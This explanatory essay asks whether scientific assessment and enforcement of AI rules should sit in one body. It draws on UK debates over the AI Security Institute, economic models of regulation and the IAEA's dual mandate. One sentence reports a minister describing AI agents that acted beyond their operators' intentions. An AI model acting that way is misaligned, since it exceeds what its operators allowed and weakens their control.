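# Should scientific assessment and enforcement of AI rules sit in one body?

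## The tasks in question and the ways to divide them

Governments that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence need both risk assessment and enforcement. Risk assessment means finding out what harm a technology or a particular system could do, how likely that harm is, and how sure anyone can be about it. Enforcement means making developers obey rules through orders, fines, bans, loss of rights or referral to a body that can impose these measures. Nuclear safeguards, climate science, food safety and aviation all need some version of both tasks, and each field has assigned them to institutions differently.

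Britain has not yet settled the question. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and has no regulatory powers. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a single statutory body to monitor the risks of AI, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Two months later the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), described AISI as "not a regulator" and assigned decisions about acceptable risk to the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. The two positions are compatible, since Parliament could create a new regulator and keep AISI as a separate body, but only the Joint Committee proposed combining monitoring and enforcement.

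### The chain of tasks

The terms "assessment" and "enforcement" are too broad to settle where a body's work should begin and end. At least seven tasks lie between a scientist's reading of the literature and a fine, and most of them depend on the output of an earlier one. A hypothetical case makes the handovers easier to follow.

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a new model, and security researchers suspect it can break into corporate networks with little human help. The suspicion would be reasonable, because the cyber abilities of frontier models have been growing quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, by AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks these models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend.

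The first task is synthesis. Scientists read the published research on AI and hacking and summarize what AI models can do in this area and how confident experts are. They describe the technology in general, without judging Alder or any other firm.

Evaluation means testing a particular model. The testers need the synthesis to know what to look for, and they need access to the model. Suppose they test Alder's model on 20 simulated company networks and it breaks into nine. They pass on the measured success rate, 45 per cent, along with its uncertainty. With only 20 trials, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that the result leaves plausible) is wide, from about 26 to 66 per cent.

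The measurement alone doesn't settle whether 45 per cent is too much. Somebody has to weigh cyberattacks on hospitals against the model's value to programmers, and to defenders who would use the same skill to find and patch holes. Risk management means deciding which risks to accept and what to do about the rest. The people responsible for it use the evaluation and consider everyone's interests to set a limit. If ministers set that limit at 50 per cent, they still have to decide whether the uncertainty counts for or against the model, because Alder's result falls below the limit but the plausible range extends well above it. Testers who settle that point themselves by calling the model "safe" or "unsafe" are making a political decision and presenting it as a statistical one.

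Setting standards turns the limit into a rule that firms can follow and outsiders can check. The standard's writers must specify which networks to use, how many trials to run, and whether the model's safeguards are on or off. For example, they might require 100 trials with the safeguards on.

Verification is checking whether a named firm (or, under a treaty, a named state) is keeping to the rule. Alder releases its model, inspectors run the standard test on the released version, and it breaks into 62 networks out of 100. The plausible range is now about 52 to 71 per cent, all of it over the limit, so the inspectors pass on a finding of violation. The laboratory work is almost the same as in the evaluation, but an error in verification can do more than mislead readers, because the firm can lose its product and the inspectors can end up in court.

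Attribution means stating who is responsible for a violation. Alder's engineers may have weakened a safeguard to make the model faster, or a company that resells access to the model may have removed the safeguard. The test score is 62 in both cases, so investigators need logs, contracts and testimony to determine which happened. They then pass on the name of the responsible party.

Enforcement starts from the finding and the name and ends in an order or a penalty. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the human rights committee wants a regulator that could pull systems off the market. Enforcement also requires a new judgement about acceptable risk. If hospitals depend on Alder's model, withdrawing it overnight might do more harm than giving the firm a month to repair it. Risk management is therefore part of both setting the limit, which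 ministers do, and responding when a firm breaks it.

People who agree that science and enforcement should be separate can still disagree about which side a task belongs on. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists functions that international bodies might perform. It puts building expert consensus on risks under science and technology, and puts audits and evaluations of compliance under rulemaking and enforcement, alongside issuing licences. Under that scheme, testing Alder's model against an agreed standard is enforcement work. In Britain, however, AISI tests models but enforces nothing. Evaluation is therefore the task most likely to be reassigned when someone changes how the work is divided.

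### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

Promotion, meaning spreading or developing a technology, is not part of the chain. Ho and colleagues list it separately, as developing frontier AI and giving people access to it. They propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access, a "Commission on Frontier AI" to build scientific consensus, and an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They leave open whether another grouping would work better.

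A body has a promotional mandate when the law requires it to develop or spread a technology that it must also keep safe. Governments often combine these aims without such a law. In the same statement to Parliament, Narayan described AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions and said the government was determined that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced AI. That aim is a policy, which is weaker than a mandate because a minister can change it.

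When people ask whether an assessor is independent, they tend to run together three conflicts, one of which is between promoting an industry and policing it. An agency that wants an industry to grow works against that goal whenever it makes a danger public. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. In the invented case, the conflict would appear if the ministry trying to persuade Alder to build a data centre also decided how hard to test Alder's model. Researchers could estimate the damage this does by comparing regulators that have a promotional mandate with regulators that have none, or by following one regulator before and after it lost the mandate.

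Combining science with political negotiation creates a different problem, because the governments that will have to act on a finding also have a say in its wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, governments approve the summaries that scientists draft. If a treaty on AI were under discussion, Alder's home government might ask for a softer sentence about hacking. Evidence of this influence would come from comparing the scientists' draft with the approved text to see what was removed.

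The tasks can also be divided by separating fact-finding from punishment. Once a finding can lead to a fine, Alder's staff have a reason to withhold their logs, and the inspectors have a reason to think about how each sentence would hold up in court. Evidence on this comes from comparing how much firms, pilots or governments disclose when penalties follow and when they do not.

Any of the three can occur alone. The climate panel promotes no technology and punishes nobody, while a food regulator with no duty to help the food industry may still frighten companies into silence. This limits what we can conclude from any single precedent. If a nuclear agency went easy on its industry because it had a duty to promote it, that would be a good reason to take promotion away from regulators, but a poor reason to forbid them their own laboratories.

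### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one body both assesses and enforces. ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes this for AISI, which would become an independent regulator with authority to oversee and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The staff who tested Alder's model would then work under the same director as those who fined Alder, with a shared budget and shared files.

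One body can also keep the two tasks apart internally through separate staff, rules or reporting lines, an arrangement called functional separation. For instance, the testing division might have the right to publish without the consent of the lawyers who bring cases. Conservation agencies offer a mild version of this. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* lists employing research scientists inside land and wildlife agencies as one way to connect research with management. How well the separation holds depends a good deal on whether the head of the body can overrule the scientists and whether anyone outside would notice if that happened.

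Institutional separation places the tasks in different organisations with their own heads and budgets. The two bodies may have a formal link, such as a duty to pass on findings, a right to request tests, or an obligation to answer a warning within a set time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written after the institute convened people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended making AISI an independent technical body with a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators. The paper argued against making AISI a regulator because it would then lose its standing as a trusted technical organisation. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the UK's health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

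Two bodies can also have no formal link. The assessors publish their findings, and the enforcers may or may not read them. Britain in 2026 is close to this arrangement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, found that AISI's testing was disconnected from regulatory action, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If Alder refused to hand over its model, AISI could not force it to.

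An organisation chart shows only part of how these tasks are divided. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British advisory body, was meant to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute judged that its effectiveness had suffered. The institute also noted that by 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to build up the AI capabilities of existing regulators. A duty to share test results with regulators achieves little if nobody there can interpret them.

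It also matters which tasks are separated. ControlAI would put AISI's testing and enforcement in one body. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to develop testing methods and standards, and to carry out evaluations where these advanced the science, but it expected companies and private assessors to do much of the testing that a new law would require. Under that plan, one organisation could design the test of Alder's model and another could run it, and neither would impose the fine.

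### Four measures of an assessment

The argument that AISI would lose trust as a regulator leaves open whose trust it would lose, and trust in what. A widely used scheme separates these possibilities. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, David Cash and colleagues published it in 2003, drawing on more than 30 case studies of scientific advice. They found that experts and decision-makers tend to have different ideas of reliable evidence, convincing argument and fair procedure, and that advice works better where an institution or procedure bridges these differences. Whether the advice has any influence then depends on three qualities, which *From regional climate models to usable information* defines.

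An assessment is credible if it meets researchers' standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. For example, the finding on Alder's model is credible if other laboratories rerun the test and get a figure near 62.

Political legitimacy concerns how the assessment was produced. The process has to be unbiased and fair, and to take account of the different parties' values, interests and concerns. Alder would want a chance to check the test set-up before publication. A foreign government that had to block the model because of the result would want some part in the process, or at least assurance that the testers were not serving a rival.

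Information is salient, in Cash and colleagues' term, when it is useful to decision-makers, meaning that it bears on a choice somebody faces and helps them make it well. A flawless study of a model that Alder withdrew last year is not salient.

An assessment needs enough of all three at once, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The scheme can also be used to judge an institution's design. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it, under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy, to ask how a committee's make-up affects its advice.

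In these terms, the Tony Blair Institute's warning is mostly about legitimacy in the eyes of developers. The institute wanted AISI to keep a "collaborative and productive relationship with industry". Moving the testers into a regulator would not in itself change how many networks Alder's model can break into, so their credibility among scientists might be unaffected. But Alder might no longer be willing to share the model, and the public might have more confidence in a tester that could act on its findings. All of these reactions can be called "trust", but they can move in opposite directions.

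Speed should be measured separately from usefulness, because lateness is a large problem in AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows about fivefold in a year, and an assessment that takes a year to write describes models far weaker than those on sale when it appears. The time from the start of the work to the finding should also be measured separately from the time between the finding and an order. Dividing the tasks may shorten the wait for a finding, because scientists can publish without a lawyer's approval, but lengthen the wait for an order. If AISI tested Alder's model in three weeks and a separate regulator then spent three months repeating the tests to a standard a court would accept, Alder could keep selling the model in the meantime.

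## What theory predicts when one body holds both tasks

Alder's testers can't be certain what their results mean, so they will sometimes warn about a harmless AI model and sometimes stay silent about a dangerous one. How often they make each mistake depends partly on its consequences for them, and a power to enforce changes those consequences. Economists and legal scholars have also modelled how officials divide their time between tasks, how firms win officials over, and what happens when several agencies have to coordinate. Joining assessment and enforcement works better than dividing them in some of these models, but worse in others.

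### The threshold for reporting a hazard

Suppose the testers put the probability that Alder's model is dangerous at p and must decide whether to report a hazard. If they report one and the model is harmless, the false alarm costs their organisation F. If they stay silent and the model is dangerous, the miss costs it M. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of silence is pM. An organisation that wants to keep its own costs down reports when

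(1 − p)F < pM, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

The reporting threshold, t, is F/(F + M). F and M represent consequences such as lawsuits, lost budgets and public blame, so they can differ widely from the harm to the public.

Enforcement might raise the threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an advisory body gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 9, so t = 0.10. Now suppose the law automatically halts a release whenever the body reports a hazard. A false alarm then loses Alder sales, and Alder may sue, so F rises to 6 and the threshold to 6/15, or 0.40. If the testers put the probability of a hazard at 25 per cent, the advisory body would report it but the enforcing body would not.

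Enforcement power can also lower the threshold, because the public may blame a body more for a disaster that it had the power to stop. If M is 24 and F is 1, the threshold falls to 0.04. The body then reports hazards that it considers only 5 per cent likely, and about 19 in 20 of those warnings are false. Only the ratio of M to F matters. If both rise in proportion, to F = 6 and M = 54, the threshold is 0.10 again and the power to enforce makes no difference.

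A higher threshold is sometimes justified, because halting a release for nothing does more harm than publishing a needless warning. The public should also want stronger evidence before a halt. When p is 25 per cent, the best response might be to publish the finding and let the release go ahead, but a law that ties the halt to the report rules that out. Legislators could separate the two, or the testers could publish p itself and leave the threshold to someone else. However, testers who know that 40 per cent triggers a halt may be tempted to report 35.

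The formula also assumes that the body loses nothing by giving a correct warning. If it loses C, the threshold becomes F/(F + M − C). With F = 6, M = 9 and C = 3, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and once C reaches M, the body never reports. This loss could be largest for an advisory body, because a firm that shares its models voluntarily can stop after a bad result.

### Where the effort goes

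The threshold governs what testers do with a result they already have, but whether they run the test at all depends on how they spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks whose employer sees only imperfect measures of performance and bases pay on them. The worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to pay more overall when strong rewards depend on a noisy measure. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

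The employer therefore has to consider the tasks together. If one of them is very hard to measure, a strong reward for the other will draw effort away from it, and the best contract may be a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the employer can divide many small tasks between two identical workers, the model recommends giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the hardest, with weaker rewards and a lighter load.

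It is harder to judge a risk estimate than to count fines and orders. If the testers gave Alder's model a 25 per cent chance of causing serious harm and it causes none, that one outcome can't show whether their estimate was sound. A joint body that ministers judge by its countable results should therefore drift towards enforcement. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is about individual jobs, and separate staff inside one organisation might be enough to prevent the drift, provided that the head of the body doesn't move the testers onto casework. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that an employer can't always separate tasks such as producing output and maintaining quality. Similarly, a body can't make one inspector responsible for the speed of a test and another for the care taken in running it.

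Governments rarely pay officials for each fine they issue. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) argued that officials respond mainly to career concerns, meaning the effect of their performance on promotion, re-election or later jobs. In his model, visible performance is ability multiplied by effort, so performance on a task reveals an official's ability only if the official works at it. If future employers ignore a task, officials have no reason to work at it, so their results reveal nothing about their ability and employers have no reason to stop ignoring it. An agency with two tasks may therefore focus on either one and neglect the other, even if the public wants both done.

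So a joint body may neglect casework in favour of research if its staff hope to move to universities or AI companies. Tirole notes that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession.

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission an agency is really pursuing. According to Tirole's earlier paper, this uncertainty weakens incentives because outsiders who don't know what an official was aiming at give less credit for success and less blame for failure. The 1999 paper also concluded that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy, which would matter to scientists who want to publish freely.

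Data on US federal agencies fit the general pattern. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) reports that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. Agencies with many programmes may also have harder jobs, so the comparison can't show that combining the programmes caused the worse performance. The conflict is clearest when an agency must both promote an industry and restrain it. An agency that tests and fines firms faces the same conflict only to the extent that its testers need the firms' goodwill.

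### Capture and credible threats

Even an agency that runs the right tests may hide the results to please a firm. Tirole models regulatory capture as officials suppressing information. They know more than the politicians they answer to, and an interest group can reward them for withholding what they know, for instance with the prospect of a job. A group therefore has more influence when it gains from the information being withheld than when it loses. If Alder may release its model unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous, Alder gains when the regulator withholds evidence. If Alder must wait until the regulator shows that the model is safe, its rivals gain instead, and Alder wants the favourable evidence disclosed.

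Dividing information among regulators can make it harder for a firm to bribe one of them to stay silent. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models several regulators who share the tasks and means of monitoring a firm, without assuming that any of them is public-spirited. In an invented example, a regulator holds a damning test result on a product made by a firm called Alder. If Alder's logs are clean, hiding the result saves the product and is worth £10 million to Alder. If the logs are also damning, Alder will probably lose the product anyway, and hiding the result is worth only £2 million.

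A regulator who has seen both the test and the logs can demand close to £10 million when the logs are clean. A regulator who has seen only the test doesn't know whether they are clean, and the most it can demand and be sure Alder will accept is £2 million. The government can therefore keep that regulator honest with a smaller reward. The argument assumes that the regulator makes only demands that the firm would accept whatever it is hiding, as Laffont and Martimort state explicitly. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could still ask for £10 million.

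Their argument supports giving two bodies their own evidence about the same firm more than it supports a chain in which an assessor must report before an enforcer can act. Suppose that any one body gives in to Alder one time in ten, independently of the others. A single body then acts on 90 per cent of the dangers it finds. In a chain of two, both must resist, so the share falls to 81 per cent. If either body can force action alone, the share rises to 99 per cent. Publishing the assessor's findings makes a chain safer, because a captured enforcer would have to ignore a public warning.

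Dividing regulators also has a drawback. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compared one regulator with two that act in turn. Having two regulators reduced the profit that the firm could make from its private information, but it also reduced economic efficiency.

Tirole also argues for two bodies because one with a narrower concern can make threats more believable. He considers a state-owned firm whose project overruns its budget. A government that weighs all the costs and benefits will finish the project whenever the benefit exceeds the remaining cost, since the money already spent can't be recovered. The managers know this, so they have little reason to control costs. If control passes to a finance ministry that cares mainly about the budget, the threat of cancellation becomes believable, as long as the prime minister doesn't step in and weigh all the costs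 and benefits again.

Alder's case is similar once hospitals depend on its model. A body responsible for both safety and continuity of service might always prefer repairing the model to withdrawing it, and Alder could plan on that. Alder could be less sure of this preference in a separate enforcer with a narrow brief, but such an enforcer might also withdraw a model that should have stayed in use.

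### Opposed advocates

The models so far concern evidence about a single question, whether a firm's product is dangerous. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered the case where evidence may exist on both sides of a decision. Tirole had set out a small version of their argument in his 1993 paper. There are two possible changes of policy, and a search costing K finds evidence for a given change with probability x. If the searches produce evidence for both changes or for neither, policy stays as it is. The investigators' reward depends only on the decision.

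Suppose the two changes are tightening and loosening the restrictions on Alder's model, and x, the chance that a search finds evidence for its change, is 0.6. An agency that gets credit only for changing policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it searches on one side. If it searches on both, it succeeds only when exactly one search finds something, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time. The second search takes extra work and lowers the chance of reward, so the agency won't make it. This holds whenever x is at least one half and the agency can't hide what it finds. If the agency can hide evidence, it may search on both sides, since its chance of success rises to 84 per cent, but it will hide one finding whenever it makes two.

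Two agencies with opposite briefs avoid the problem. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), here 24 per cent, so a reward of K/0.24 for winning just covers the cost of its search. But an advocate who finds unfavourable evidence has no reason to disclose it, and policy may stay unchanged because one side hid evidence and the other found none. Tirole (2023) notes in *Socially Responsible Agencies* that advocates also need a referee, such as a prime minister who decides between two ministries.

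The advantage of advocates in Tirole's example disappears if the government can reward evidence directly, since a single investigator paid K/x for each finding would search on both sides. Scientists get some direct reward through publication and reputation, so the argument for advocates is probably weaker for them than for lawyers. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the analysis and also covers contracts that reward the information itself, concludes that partisans cost a decision-maker less to hire than impartial experts.

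Advocacy supports having separate bodies argue for opposing sides, which is different from separating assessment from enforcement. For example, one office could look for dangers while the developer has to make the case for safety, and both could argue before a regulator with its own scientists.

### What goes missing at the boundary

One advantage of joining the tasks is that the people who understand the evidence are there when enforcers use it. Suppose that most of the 62 break-ins in Alder's test came through one old program that few hospitals still run. The testers know this, but the form they send to a separate enforcer has space only for the score, so the enforcer orders a withdrawal when a patch would have been enough. Separation can also keep information from getting back to the testers. Investigators who obtain Alder's logs learn how people misuse the model in practice, which the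 testers need to know to design the next test.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) formally models the case for combining missions in one agency, prompted by the reorganisation of US agencies after the Gulf oil spill and the housing crash. Uncertainty about which goal has priority harms an agency with competing missions, but keeping the missions together can still be better if the work behind them requires coordination. In the model, coordination becomes more important as the uncertainty becomes more damaging.

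Whether to combine the tasks then depends largely on whether doing both makes the work easier for the same person. Holmstrom and Milgrom distinguish this from the case where the results are merely more valuable together, which has no important effect on how an employer should design jobs. A fine may be worth more to the public when good science supports it, but that gives officials no extra reason to do the science. An inspector who built a test, however, can probably run it faster and explain it better in court, which is a reason to combine the jobs.

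Even with separate bodies, each task needs someone clearly in charge. In the 2023 paper, Tirole warns that when several agencies pursue the same goal, nobody may be accountable for it and firms have to guess what each agency will require. He also opposes giving one agency a broad set of missions, so his position implies narrow tasks, each assigned to one agency.

### Remedies short of a split

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, used multitask theory to explain why US agencies may neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more easily measured ones. This can happen even when no industry has captured the agency and its officials share Congress's aims, because Congress can't be sure of either and still judges the officials by what it can measure. Biber also compares six remedies.

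| Remedy | US example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature makes the decision | Congress chooses wilderness areas | Frees the agency from the conflict | Uses up the time that delegation saves |
| Split the agency | Atomic Energy Commission | Lets each agency concentrate on its own goal | Agencies may still have to coordinate; some goals are inseparable |
| Change the agency's mission from within | Compulsory environmental impact statements | Can lead the agency to measure the neglected goal better | May need outside enforcement; may overcorrect |
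| Another agency comments | Wildlife agencies comment on dam licences | Brings in information from a body without the conflict | Has little force unless the legislature takes an interest |
| Another agency reviews and can block | White House budget office reviews regulations | Puts more pressure on the agency | Slows decisions; needs the president's backing |
| Another agency applies a legal limit that citizens can enforce in court | Endangered Species Act | Offers the strongest potential enforcement | Brings litigation and delay; may overcorrect |

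Biber expects splitting tasks between agencies to help only in limited cases. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would need a coordinator, who would face the same conflict. Likewise, if AI assessment and enforcement were split, someone would still have to weigh the danger of Alder's model against the hospitals' need for it.

The last three remedies link two bodies with increasing strength. An AI assessor could comment on a regulator's decisions, block them, or issue findings that citizens could take to court. Biber treats these as points on a continuum, since even a comment carries more weight if a court may later rely on it. Stronger links can cause paralysis. He cites the Port of Oakland, where several agencies with narrow goals each held a veto, and years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how to dredge San Francisco Bay.

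### What to look for in real institutions

Several of these models could explain why an enforcing body reports few hazards, but the body's files would look different under each. If its threshold for reporting is high, the files would contain completed tests and worrying estimates that it never published, perhaps with many estimates just below the level that triggers a halt. Reports should increase if legislators remove the automatic link between estimates and halts. They should also increase after a disaster for which the public blames the body, and a larger share of them should then be false alarms.

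If budgets and staff had drifted from testing towards work that ministers measure or future employers value, the tests would be missing altogether. Protecting the testers' time and budget should then bring the tests back without reorganising the body.

If firms capture a regulator, it should leave out findings about the firms with the most to offer its officials. A second body with its own access to those firms would find the missing problems. A regulator that cannot make credible threats might publish everything and still settle repeatedly with the same firms on easy terms.

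The advocacy model predicts that a single investigator who gets credit only for changing policy will produce one-sided files. Investigators arguing opposite sides should produce more evidence, but also more cases in which policy stays the same.

If the argument for joining the two tasks is right, splitting them should cause several problems. Enforcers would repeat the assessors' tests or ask for details that the reports left out, and orders would take longer to follow from findings. Courts or ministers would overturn more of those orders because the enforcer had misread the evidence. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates* says that separating conflicting missions inside one organisation can also lead to neglected goals and poor coordination, so some of these problems may appear under functional separation too.

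## Promoting a technology while policing it

Theory predicts trouble when one agency must both promote an industry and restrain it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had both duties since 1957, and many writers on AI take it as a model. US regulators of nuclear power and aviation, and Japanese regulators of nuclear power, worked under similar arrangements until legislators took promotion away from them.

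### The bargain behind the Statute

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, says in Article II that the agency must try to speed up and increase atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity around the world. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. Article III lists the functions that serve these aims. The agency encourages research, supplies materials and equipment, spreads information and trains scientists. It also sets safety standards and runs safeguards, which are checks that states don't divert nuclear material or equipment to weapons.

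The Statute's safeguards covered only what the agency itself supplied and any other activity that the states concerned asked it to check. Policing therefore began largely as a condition of the agency's help. The task grew much larger after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force and required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

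The agency both promotes nuclear technology and polices it because each side in the negotiations wanted one of those duties. In a speech in December 1953, the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed an agency that would take in nuclear material from the United States and the Soviet Union and share it out for peaceful use. Kelsey Davenport (2022), in *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, points out that the speech didn't mention safeguards. Negotiators saw the need for them once they considered that a state might use the shared material to build a bomb. Developing countries suspected that inspections were a way for the great powers to keep the technology to themselves.

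*History of the IAEA*, by the former IAEA official David Fischer, describes the bargaining that followed. India wanted to put off discussing safeguards until the agency was negotiating with individual governments, and France backed India in opposing checks on natural uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada kept most of the inspection powers in the text, but India won a phrase limiting them to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". The negotiators also agreed that compulsory dues would pay for safeguards, while voluntary contributions became the main source of funds for technical assistance.

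Little of this worked as planned. By 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, and a United Nations conference had already made most of the secret technology public. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that the agency had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. Instead, it gave technical assistance to developing countries and promoted radioactive isotopes. It hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

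### How the agency divides its money and staff

The IAEA practises functional separation. Safeguards and technical cooperation (the current name for technical assistance) have their own departments, each under a deputy director general. But one Director General appoints and organises all the staff and answers to one Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets out how the IAEA divides its money. The table combines the agency's running costs for 2026, which members fund mainly through compulsory dues, with the cost of the technical cooperation projects it expects to carry out for individual countries that year.

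| Programme | Regular running costs (€ million) | Technical cooperation projects (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for health, food and environment | 48.5 | 75.0 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 34.1 |
| Verification | 171.4 | 0 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 0.7 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 0 |
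| Total | 436.1 | 129.1 |

Verification takes 39 per cent of the regular running costs, more than any other programme. Managing technical cooperation takes only 7 per cent, but that excludes the projects themselves. If promotion covers nuclear power, other nuclear techniques and technical cooperation, including its projects, spending on it comes to about €222 million, more than the €171 million for verification.

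Most of this promotion has little to do with reactors. About €35 million of the project money is for human health, which includes cancer treatment, and less than €7 million is for nuclear power. Inspectors have a weaker conflict of interest when their colleagues supply radiotherapy machines than they would if those colleagues sold power stations.

The IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear technology on a large scale. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Its technical cooperation reached 151 countries and territories that year, according to the IAEA. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a 2026 column by John Carlson and John Tilemann for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, puts the number of inspectors at about 800.

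The old division between compulsory and voluntary money has blurred. For 2026 the agency was seeking €40 million from donors for verification, on top of the regular budget. Nuclear security, which covers protecting material from theft and sabotage, had €7 million from the regular budget and needed €43 million more. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. The G77 (2026) warned in May that relying too heavily on these contributions could damage the agency's independence.

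### Does promotion weaken inspection?

The German physicist Götz Neuneck (2017) wrote that the agency's mandate was contradictory from the start. But a contradictory mandate does not necessarily change what inspectors do, so critics need evidence of how inspectors have behaved.

The Statute's drafters expected the Board to examine each "Agency project" and attach safeguards to it. According to Fischer, the agency soon came to treat ordinary technical assistance as separate from these projects, so it needed neither the Board's case-by-case approval nor safeguards. This removed the intended check on promotion, although much of the assistance was training and expert advice, which inspectors can't count and seal as they can uranium.

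The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, examined the assistance programme in 2009. American officials had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects and identified 43 that carried some risk of helping a weapons programme. The IAEA approved 34 of those 43. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that make and recycle reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This pattern could also arise if governments that already wanted a bomb asked for this kind of help. Neither finding shows that inspectors overlook violations, because both concern what promotion spreads, which would be worrying even if inspectors were impartial.

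The case for bias in the inspections rests more on motive. In September 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, opened the agency's annual conference by praising the "silent work" of its inspectors (UN News, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026). In the same speech he highlighted estimates that the world's nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060. A leader who also advocates nuclear power has a reason to dislike findings that would frighten customers away. The countries that receive assistance also help to govern the agency and approve its budget. In a February 2026 statement, the G77 (2026) cited Article II in support of reliable funding for technical cooperation and complained that both the regular budget and the assistance fund were too small.

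Defenders of the mandate reply that without promotion the agency would have far fewer places to inspect. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for peace* that the double mandate was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy and success, an argument discussed in *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024). Assistance was the agency's "selling point", and it attracted a wide membership, which gave safeguards a wide reach. Cooperation on civilian technology also kept scientists and diplomats of the opposing Cold War blocs meeting in person. Davenport reads the same history as an exchange in which states accepted control over how they used the technology in return for access to it.

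The reviewers were not entirely persuaded. Akira Kurosaki asked how seriously the agency's leaders had worried about its survival, which matters if the claim is that they used promotion to ensure the agency survived. Melina Antonia Buns noted that the account leaves out the nuclear industry. That omission makes it hard to judge whether companies that stood to gain from promotion also influenced the inspections.

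Weak safeguards also have causes unrelated to the agency's promotional duty. Davenport describes how a committee of states drew up the rules for inspections under the non-proliferation treaty in the early 1970s. Uranium-exporting countries successfully lobbied to exempt uranium that had not yet been processed. The committee also required states to give inspectors only the minimum information they needed, and left "verification" undefined. Iraq later exploited these limits by building a weapons programme outside its declared activities. An inspectorate with no promotional duty would have had the same rules, since exporters would have brought their commercial interest in nuclear trade to any negotiation.

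Money is another cause. Carlson and Tilemann report that the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the agency's annual budget, have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received large payments soon. The main Western contributors have also tried for decades to hold budgets flat, which means cuts in real terms when prices rise.

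The timing doesn't fit a simple trade-off between promotion and policing either. In Fischer's account, the agency launched two comprehensive safeguards systems between 1964 and 1971, when reactor orders were surging and optimism about nuclear power was at its height. Promotion and policing grew together because the superpowers wanted both. Fischer attributes the new systems to warmer relations between Washington and Moscow, whose views on safeguards had begun to converge in 1963.

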